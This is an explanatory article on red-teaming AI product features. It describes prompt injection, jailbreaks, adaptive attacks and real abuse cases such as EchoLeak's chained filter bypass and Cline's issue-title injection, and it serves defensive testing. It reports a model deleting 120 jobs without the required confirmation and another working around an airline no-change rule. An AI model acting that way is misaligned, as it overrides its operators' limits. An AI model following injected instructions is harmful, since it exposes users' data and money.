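# Red-teaming AI features in business products: testing for abuse as well as for correct behaviour

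## What an AI feature is and what it means to red-team one

An AI feature is a part of a product that uses a language model, such as the support chat on a shop's website, the button in an email program that summarises a long thread, or the search box that answers in sentences. The term covers the model and the instructions, data sources, tools and filters a company puts around it. Red-teaming a feature means probing it as an adversary would, adjusting to its responses, to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. The practice began in military exercises, passed into computer security, and reached language models only in the last few years.

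Companies that add AI features seldom train the model. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which a few organisations train general-purpose models and many others build products on them. A weakness in a model can appear in every product built on it. Each product also adds its own weaknesses, because it connects the model to data and systems that the model's developer knows nothing about.

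In an invented example, a retailer's website has a support assistant that answers questions about delivery and returns, looks up orders, reads files that customers upload, and can refund up to £50 without human approval. The retailer's team has written 200 test questions of the sort customers ask every day, and the assistant passes 98% of them, failing four. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes similar assistants that retailers, travel firms and telecoms companies already run on Anthropic's models. The guide recommends a simple design in which one model works in a loop, with standing instructions and tools that call the company's existing search, cart and stock systems.

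### One request, from message to refund

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists five common components of an LLM-based application: an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model itself and an output filter. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds tools, and separates those that fetch information, such as the retailer's order look-up, from those that change something in the world, such as its refund function.

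Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, attaches the delivery note as a PDF and asks for the money back.

1. The input filter screens the message before the model receives it. OpenAI's guide shows several filters in layers, with simple rules such as length limits and lists of banned terms working alongside small models that flag off-topic or unsafe requests.
2. The retailer's software assembles a prompt. First comes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which set the tone, the subjects to avoid and the conditions for a refund. The software then searches the retailer's policy pages for passages on damaged goods and adds them, a technique that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The customer's message and the text of the PDF go in as well.
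3. The model processes all this text and generates what comes next. Here its output is a request to use the order look-up. Ordinary software runs the look-up and adds the result to the text: one kettle, £32, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. This time its output is a call to the refund tool for £32, and the retailer's payment system sends the money.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. The output filter checks that reply for personal data or harmful content, and the customer reads that the refund is on its way.

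In products with tools, IMDA notes, the output filter may also check each tool call before it runs. The £50 limit could be written into the system prompt or enforced by a check in the payment software. The software check is much safer. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software-security community, warns that a control that exists only in a system prompt does not hold against injected instructions.

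Most of the problems start in step 2, which combines text from at least three authors (the retailer, the customer and whoever wrote the PDF) into one block. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, which lets an attacker put instructions where the software expects data.

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a style of query that stops the database from ever running a user's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of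 a word) from all the text so far, and no part of that text carries a binding label of "instruction" or "data". The two accounts are compatible, since NIST describes where the flaw comes from and David C describes how far it can be repaired. But David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist, and security staff who trained on websites may well expect one.

### The basic terms

The vocabulary of testing and the vocabulary of attack overlap, and people in the field use both loosely. The table gives the plain meanings.

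| Term | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | Checking that the feature does what it should on the requests its builders had in mind | Asking how long customers have to return shoes, and comparing the answer with the policy |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers | Putting the same 200 questions to two models and comparing the scores |
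| Penetration test | An attempt by security experts, at the owner's request, to break into a computer system | Trying to reach the order database through a flaw in the login page |
| Red-teaming | Probing a system as an adversary would, adjusting to its responses | Playing a dishonest customer who changes the story each time the assistant declines a refund |
| Jailbreak | Input meant to make a model ignore its safety rules | Dressing up a request for abusive text as a piece of fiction |
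| Direct prompt injection | A user's own message that tries to override the developer's instructions | A chat message that purports to replace the retailer's refund rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material the feature reads | A delivery note with concealed text aimed at the assistant |

IMDA likens a benchmark to an exam, with a question paper (the dataset), a grading scale (the metric) and a marker (the evaluator). The evaluator may be a simple rule, a person or another language model. The retailer's suite is a small private benchmark, but a respectable one, since IMDA suggests at least 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic. However, it samples the requests the team expected, so it doesn't cover the unexpected ones an abuser would look for.

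The line between penetration testing and red-teaming is less clear. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) takes its distinction from the computer-security literature, where penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a system, while red-teamers first model an adversary and then work out what they could exploit. At the retailer, penetration testers would start from the login page, and red-teamers from a person who wants £50 they are not owed. The company needs both. IMDA states that testing with hostile prompts is only one part of security assurance, since an AI feature also inherits the ordinary vulnerabilities of the software around it.

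"Jailbreak" and "direct prompt injection" cause more confusion, because IMDA treats them as the same thing and NIST does not. NIST puts both under "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the main user of the system. A jailbreak attacks the restrictions that keep a model from producing certain outputs, while a direct prompt injection tries to displace instructions that should rank higher, such as the system prompt. A single message can do both. NIST's distinction is more useful for a business. A customer who gets the assistant to write something obscene has jailbroken it, but one who uses direct prompt injection to get a refund for a parcel that arrived safely costs the retailer money and may never use a word that a content filter would flag.

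In indirect prompt injection, the attacker need not use the feature. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application. NIST adds that the person harmed is often the feature's own user, who made an innocent request without knowing that the web page or file contained instructions.

The retailer's upload function could fall under either kind. If a dishonest customer plants instructions in their own PDF, the attack is direct by NIST's reasoning, because the attacker is the main user. IMDA classifies by the route the text takes and lists user-uploaded files among the carriers of indirect injection. The route is the better guide for planning tests, because a filter that inspects only the chat box will miss the PDF, whoever wrote it.

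### How the word reached AI

Histories of the term "red-teaming" trace it to war games but explain the colour differently. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes back to the Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red ones for its enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with coining the term and links the red to the Soviet Union. On either account, the settled method by the Cold War was to assign some of your own people to act as the enemy and see where the plan fails.

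Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. Similar groups in the 1990s were called "tiger teams". After the attacks of September 2001, red teams began to test locks and badge checks and try to deceive staff, as well as attack networks.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended extending red-teaming to AI before the current products existed. It left several questions open, including what skills people need to undermine an AI system and how far those overlap with the skills needed to build one. Few people in AI paid attention until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, more than 2,000 volunteers had gathered at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, to provoke leading models into producing harmful content. In October 2023, a US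 presidential executive order, since rescinded, mentioned red-teaming eight times.

The term "red-teaming" changed meaning when it moved from security to AI. A security red team tries to break into a system. Red-teaming a language model, as Gillespie and colleagues describe it, increasingly means provoking the model to say something it should not, which a user can do by accident or on purpose. The executive order defined the term broadly, to include "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and undesirable behaviour in general, as well as misuse.

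### Several practices under one name

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six published red-teaming exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or what counted as success. The systems tested included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some teams did a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Some teams were made up of subject experts with few limits on their time, while others were crowdworkers with limited time, who tended to go back to whichever harm was easiest to produce and left the harder ones untested.

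Practitioners also differ in how they understand red-teaming. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of attack prompts, and found that a person's disciplinary background shaped whether they saw the job as exploration or as classification. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation, in which one model writes the attacks and another marks the results, also starts to blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking.

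IMDA addresses the confusion over the term by distinguishing two kinds of red-teaming. Cybersecurity red-teaming covers an application's full technical stack and the classic risks to its integrity and availability. Content red-teaming covers what the application produces, and this is what IMDA means by "red-teaming" alone in its kit. The kit's definition also doesn't require an adversary, so harmless but confusing prompts and imitations of ordinary users count as red-teaming too.

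IMDA has some evidence for that second choice. In late 2024 it ran an exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence in which specialists from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias, working in their own languages. They found bias in everyday use as well as under attack, most often as assumptions about women and caregiving. A team that tested only with attacks could have missed much of it.

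The split between stack and content is harder to justify for a product that can act. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of security red-teaming and that separating the two communities weakens both, because AI testers overlook the non-AI components and security testers lack expertise in AI. Majumdar and colleagues similarly object that most current work examines the model and neglects the system around it. The retailer's assistant supports both arguments. Chat messages persuade it, which is a content problem, and money then leaves an account, which is a problem for the payment system. Testing only the content or only the payment system would miss part of the failure.

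The sense of "red-teaming" that suits a product team is more plainly called "abuse testing". It means checking what someone trying to misuse the feature can make it do with its tools, files and filters in place. Benign probing is still worth the time, but it fits more naturally with functional testing because it checks how the feature treats people who mean no harm.

The ambiguity matters when companies buy from one another. If a supplier tells the retailer that its model has been red-teamed, the retailer learns very little. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning an exercise, and the first few are equally useful to put to a supplier: which version of which system did the testers attack, what safeguards were already in place, and what threat did they have in mind? If the testers attacked only the bare model, they have not tested whether a customer could talk the retailer's AI feature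 into giving a refund.

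## Why passing functional tests says little about abuse

The retailer's assistant scores 98% on its test questions, but that score is poor evidence of how it will respond to someone trying to get £50 they aren't owed. That person will send messages that aren't in the test and will keep trying after the first refusal.

### Expected users and opponents

Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, explains that teams usually design test data to match what the model will receive in the product, but choose adversarial data for its chance of causing a failure. The difference matters most for rare inputs. If one customer in 10,000 uploads a doctored delivery note, a random sample of 200 requests has about a 2% chance of containing at least one. The retailer's team would be right to leave such notes out of a functional test, which is meant to resemble an ordinary day.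 But a dishonest customer chooses what to upload, and will upload another doctored note once one has worked.

Functional tests and abuse tests also define failure differently. A functional test has a known right answer, so an assistant fails if it tells customers they have 14 days to return shoes when the policy allows 30. An abuse tester starts with a result that must never happen, such as a large refund without human approval, and counts any way of reaching it as a failure. The assistant might correctly refuse to refund an £80 order in one go but then issue two £40 refunds, and it would still pass a test that checks only for the refusal.

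A model can find a loophole in a rule even when nobody is attacking it. In one benchmark for customer-service models, an airline does not allow changes to its cheapest tickets, and the model is expected to refuse them. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the customer's cabin and then changed the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considered it legitimate. *Claude Opus 4.5* (thezvi) quotes Anthropic's finding that the behaviour stopped once the policy said it was meant to prevent any path to a change, not only a direct one. A real airline might be pleased or annoyed by the workaround, but it can't decide which until someone has written down the result it wants to prevent, as well as the request it expects the model to refuse.

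A score of 98% is also an average, and it treats the four failures as equal. The retailer can tolerate four muddled delivery dates, but a single unauthorised route to the refund tool is more serious, because it is all a dishonest customer needs. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, shows how much an average can obscure. CAISI staff hid instructions for five malicious tasks in material that an AI agent would read, and the agent carried them out 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless email, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The ransom task succeeded much less often than the average, but CAISI argues that an attack with such serious consequences should not be ignored just because its success rate is low.

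### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The retailer's 200 questions stay the same whatever the assistant answers, so the team can compare scores from month to month. But they don't test how the assistant responds to a dishonest customer who changes their story after each refusal.

CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when attackers adapt them to a specific model. It tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 using AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich for testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in three simulated workplaces it wasn't designed for, so an attacker may not need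 detailed knowledge of a company's systems.

The model is now old, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has appeared repeatedly since. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and co-authors, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. (The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal.) Against attackers who adapted to each defence and used substantial resources, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On a small open model, defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could see the results and revise.

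Some defences do hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was after secrets in the model's instructions, and a filter can recognise a known secret more easily than an undeserved refund. Still, the result supports putting the retailer's £50 limit in the payment software.

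### The reply and everything behind it

A functional tester mostly reads the assistant's reply. "Your refund is on its way" may be polite and accurate even if the refund should never have been issued, so an abuse tester also has to inspect the tool calls, order records and payments.

David C suggests estimating the worst case by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. He describes the model as a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. The retailer's assistant can look up orders and pay out money. If the look-up tool can open any order in the database, not just those of the customer in the chat, an attacker could get every customer's address.

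What the model connects to also affects how often attacks work. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's early 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding document retrieval or making small changes to the system prompt made applications less safe. Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency, therefore test the assembled application from the outside, as a user would meet it. The retailer should do the same, and its results from before it added the upload function no longer apply to the assistant customers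 use.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Most functional tests put each question once. An attacker can ask again, and small chances add up quickly.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

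1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt at abuse has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance, 20 attempts are enough to give a 64% chance of at least one success.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
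| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A one per cent success rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's testing, and describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". One person could send 100 messages to a free support chat in an evening, and the messages could also come from several people.

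Real attempts are not independent, however, and measured results can fall well below the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. CAISI found a similar shortfall when it tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%.

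Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which analyses repeated attempts to jailbreak several leading models with 159 harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance of success rose with the number of attempts much as the formula predicts. The average across requests rose more slowly, because some requests were so unlikely to succeed that they kept failing long after the easy ones had succeeded. On one small model, Llama 3 8B, no request was this hard. All of them eventually succeeded, and the average rose much faster.

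Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker might want any of several forbidden results from the retailer's assistant. Half of them have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker can expect to have achieved 87% of the possible results, which is 43% of the total, compared with the 63% in the table. The lower figure shouldn't reassure the retailer much, because an attacker can give up on whatever never works and concentrate on the results that are possible.

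Learning, by contrast, raises the chance of success. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, 20 attempts succeed at least once about 90% of the time, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%. A customer who posts a successful trick online also makes it easier for the next person to succeed. But the retailer can stop an attacker partway through. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal them early, and suspending an account after ten suspicious claims prevents it from making 100. The 63% figure is a useful warning about small percentages, but it could be too high or too low for a particular product.

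### Misuse cases and abuse cases

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Many of them plan software with use cases, which describe a complete interaction between a user and a system, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted this method for security. It defined an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, someone who uses it or someone else with a stake in it. The harm has to occur, so an outsider who obtains an encryption key has not yet completed an abuse case, but one who then posts the key on a public website has.

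McDermott and Fox give the abuser a separate role, even if the same person is also an ordinary user, and describe that role's resources, skills and long-term aims. The retailer would have a "dishonest customer" alongside its "customer". They also let one abuse case cover a family of interactions, because nobody knows in advance where the flaws will be. The dishonest customer's abuse case would cover false stories in the chat, hidden text in a PDF and a series of small refunds.

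In *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl (2000) introduced a similar idea, the misuse case, which describes something a system should not allow. A year later, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, they worked through the example of an online shop and observed that many threats need only the system's normal functions. A crook can flood the shop by repeatedly registering as a new customer, and someone can cheat the retailer by using the refund process as designed.

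Sindre and Opdahl also treat what must not happen as a requirement and how the software prevents it as a design decision. The retailer can therefore write "nobody receives a refund for goods that arrived safely" before anyone knows how to enforce it. In an article for requirements engineers, van Deursen and Cannegieter recommend abuse and misuse cases but note that these are still not in common use.

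Language models make this older problem harder because their output varies. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, contrasts a discount calculator, which either returns the right number or is broken, with a model that could summarise a meeting in many acceptable ways. The model's decisions can also vary, which is a greater difficulty for abuse testing. The assistant may decline a false claim on Monday and accept the same message on Tuesday, so a tester who sees one refusal learns that the attack can fail, but little about how often it does.

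Telephone networks once also lacked a boundary between instructions and data. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control commands to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for commands, so the retailer has much more to test. On an ordinary website, security testers can list the places where the software might treat a visitor's text as a command, but for the assistant that list includes every piece of text the model reads, such as the chat, the uploaded PDF and the delivery instructions saved with an old order.

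### Negative tests and accidental harm

Good functional test suites have long included negative cases, which check that software rejects bad input, and edge cases at the limits of what it should accept. McDermott and Fox's own example of an ordinary use case, a balance inquiry at a cash machine, includes a customer who types the wrong PIN three times and loses the card.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. In a simulated session that Anthropic reported in July 2026, a user asked Claude Opus 5 to clean up a batch of computing jobs. A system message then required fresh confirmation from the user for any deletion. The model treated the earlier request as confirmation and deleted all 120 jobs. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, also notes that a harmless query can accidentally resemble an attack.

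The objection is right about individual tests. A message claiming that a parcel never arrived could belong to either suite, and its wording wouldn't show which. But someone writing a negative case starts from a known rule and checks whichever violation comes to mind, while an abuse tester starts from the forbidden result and keeps searching for a way to reach it. The cash-machine example covers a stranger who guesses the PIN, but not a thief who has watched the owner type it and follows every step correctly. Zhou treats misuse as a separate category of risk for this reason, so that teams plan dedicated tests for it instead of assuming the normal ones are enough.

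Functional tests do provide strong evidence about abuse when ordinary code enforces the rule. NVISO says traditional testing still suits the parts around the model, such as login checks and limits on how often someone can send a request. If the payment software caps each refund at £50, tests at £49.99, £50 and £50.01 show that no message to the assistant is likely to produce a single refund of £60, but they don't show whether a message could produce two refunds of £30.

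| Fault at the retailer | Functional testing | Abuse testing |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the wrong deadline for returns | Finds it by comparing the answer with the policy | Seldom looks for it |
| The assistant rejects a genuine claim for a cracked kettle | Finds it as a false refusal, meaning a legitimate request that the feature wrongly blocks | Can miss it, or count the refusal as a success |
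| The payment software accepts a refund of £50.01 | Finds it cheaply with a test at the limit | May find it, with more effort |
| Two refunds of £40 avoid the need for human approval | Misses it unless someone thought of it beforehand | Can find it by looking for any route to the money |
| Hidden text in a PDF triggers a refund | Misses it, because ordinary customers' files contain no such text | Can find it by attacking through files as well as the chat |

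False refusals are the main reason to run functional and abuse tests on the same version of the product. Goh and colleagues warn that safety scores do not measure usefulness. An assistant that refused every refund would get a perfect score on a refund fraud test, but it would anger the retailer's honest customers by refusing them too.

### Benchmarks and red-teaming

A benchmark made up entirely of attacks is not necessarily red-teaming. AgentDojo, for example, gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking systems, and plants malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. A company can test every model on the same tasks and planted instructions, so it can use the results to choose between two models or check whether an update has made a model perform worse.

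Red-teaming is a search for weaknesses, so its results depend on who does the searching and how much time they have. That makes scores from two exercises hard to compare, but the team learns about specific weaknesses in its own product, including some that nobody had thought to put in a benchmark. CAISI found a large gap between benchmark and red-teaming results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Public benchmarks may also fit the product poorly. Goh and colleagues found that most did not match their organisation's list of risks, and that models might have seen some of the questions in training. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts, used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, and tried them on two public-facing chatbots. The tests exposed risks early enough for developers to address them before launch. But the list is still fixed, despite its size, and Goh and colleagues caution that a perfect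 score does not imply zero risk.

Competitions combine some of the strengths of both, since many people attack the same models at once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on a robust model often worked on less robust ones too, but attacks on less robust models seldom worked on more robust ones. So if people developed an old collection of attacks against less robust models, a current model may resist them all and still be vulnerable to new ones.

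Benchmark results have improved greatly in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of those hidden in emails, files and other material. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses.

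These are real gains, and the retailer has good reason to prefer a model that scores well. But as TechRepublic points out, the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. None of those environments contained the retailer's refund tool or its rules about damaged kettles, so the retailer still needs its own red team. When the team finds a weakness, it can store the attack as a regression test and rerun it after each change to check that the failure has not returned. This test has the same limits as other fixed tests, because an updated model may resist the stored wording and still accept a new version of the same trick.

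## How deployed AI features have been abused

The retailer's dishonest customer is invented, but people have abused real products in much the same way. Most of the early public cases were jokes at a company's expense. Cases since 2025 have included stolen accounts, a hijacked software release and a flaw that made corporate email accessible to outsiders.

### Three chatbots from 2023 and 2024

A Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. In December 2023, a visitor, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with whatever a customer said, then offered one dollar for a new SUV. The chatbot accepted and described the deal as legally binding. After Bakke posted the screenshots, other people tried their own versions. The dealership took the chatbot down, and nobody got a car for a dollar.

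A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery firm DPD in Britain, was trying to trace a missing parcel. DPD's chatbot couldn't help, so Beauchamp got it to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

Neither chatbot could sign a contract or spend money, so the harm was embarrassment. An abuse tester could have checked for both failures in an afternoon by trying to make a chatbot promise something the company would never honour, and then write something the company wouldn't want made public. If DPD's explanation is right, the tester would also have needed to repeat the tests after the update.

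In November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot an ordinary question about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

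Air Canada's chatbot failed functionally. An honest customer asked the sort of question it was there to answer, and a test that compared the reply with the policy would have caught the mistake. The dealership's chatbot also made a promise the company never intended, but only because Bakke set out to get one. That difference probably matters in law too, because Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires reasonable reliance on what the company said. Someone who has just told a chatbot to agree to everything would struggle to show that they reasonably relied on its answer.

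News reports often group abuse with incorrect behaviour. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, lists both jailbreaks and made-up company policies as chatbot security problems. A company that treated Air Canada's mistake as a security problem would assign it to the wrong testers.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use it to extract company data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

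The attack used indirect prompt injection. The attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to help answer a question, and hidden instructions in the email then directed the model to send private information out through a link. The employee didn't have to click on anything, so the researchers called it a "zero-click" flaw. Microsoft had built defences against this kind of attack, but Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the researchers chained several bypasses to get past both a classifier meant to detect injected instructions and a filter that removed links. Testing each defence separately could easily have missed this combination.

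Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first flaw of its kind in an AI product, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying problem of a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. The retailer's assistant already looks up private orders and reads strangers' PDFs, so it will have all three if the retailer lets it send email or show links to outside websites.

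Microsoft finished fixing the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs said that an attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context, which is the text available to the model when it answered. Microsoft says no attacker reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

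A team could look for a similar flaw by putting a made-up secret in an internal document and sending the mailbox an email containing a harmless planted instruction. It would then ask the assistant an ordinary question and check the outgoing traffic for the secret.

### Cline and the public issue

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, set up a model to sort the bug reports and requests, or "issues", that people file on its project page at GitHub, a site where developers share code. The tool's users never saw this feature, but anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the model could also run commands on the machine that processed the issues, so instructions in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's commands.

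The sorting job could read Cline's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions, so an attacker who tampered with that storage could reach the publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the feature within 30 minutes. By then someone else had already used the flaw to steal the credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft to 27 January. Cline began replacing the credentials after Khan's disclosure, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of the tool, which stayed up for about eight hours.

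The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. Cline says this was harmless and that nobody took user data. The blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) considers it more serious, because OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on. The attacker could have chosen something worse. The 4,000 in the post's title is the number of downloads, which may exceed the number of machines because one developer or automated system can download a package several times.

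Nobody has established the motive. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* considers the evidence more consistent with a research demonstration than with a malicious campaign. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Khan denies testing on Cline's own project and says the tests used a copy. Whoever published the altered version put unwanted software on strangers' computers, which goes well beyond what a demonstration requires.

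Cline removed the AI sorting, replaced its long-lived npm tokens and started work on a formal process for handling reports of flaws. Checking whether the model sorted bugs correctly would not have revealed these weaknesses. Before launch, the company needed to run the test Khan later ran on a copy, filing an issue that contained a harmless instruction to see whether the model followed it. A tester would then list everything else that machine could reach, including anything it shared with the publishing job.

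### Instagram's account recovery assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant to help Facebook and Instagram users with account problems. One AI-assisted tool could send locked-out Instagram users a link to reset their password. Attackers got it to send the link for someone else's account to their own email address just by asking, with no jailbreak or hidden text.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, blames a bug that stopped a separate piece of code from checking that the email address belonged to the account. Meta wrote that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended". That diagnosis is plausible, but it is a poor defence of the product, because people lost their accounts through the feature as a whole. A red team that examined only the model's replies might have found nothing wrong, since the tool was meant to offer to send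 reset links.

*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified 20,225 people, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general. The filing dates the first thefts to around 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The attackers could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, but Meta said it didn't know whether they had. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* lists the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora among the accounts affected, and reports that thieves sold many of the well-known ones.

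Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove who they were. It also promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and began a review of similar recovery systems.

To test for this flaw, a tester with two accounts only has to ask for the first account's reset link to be sent to the second account's address, then check which inbox receives it. A good functional test suite could have included this as a negative case, because a locked-out customer might innocently give a new address.

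### Business products in the second half of 2026

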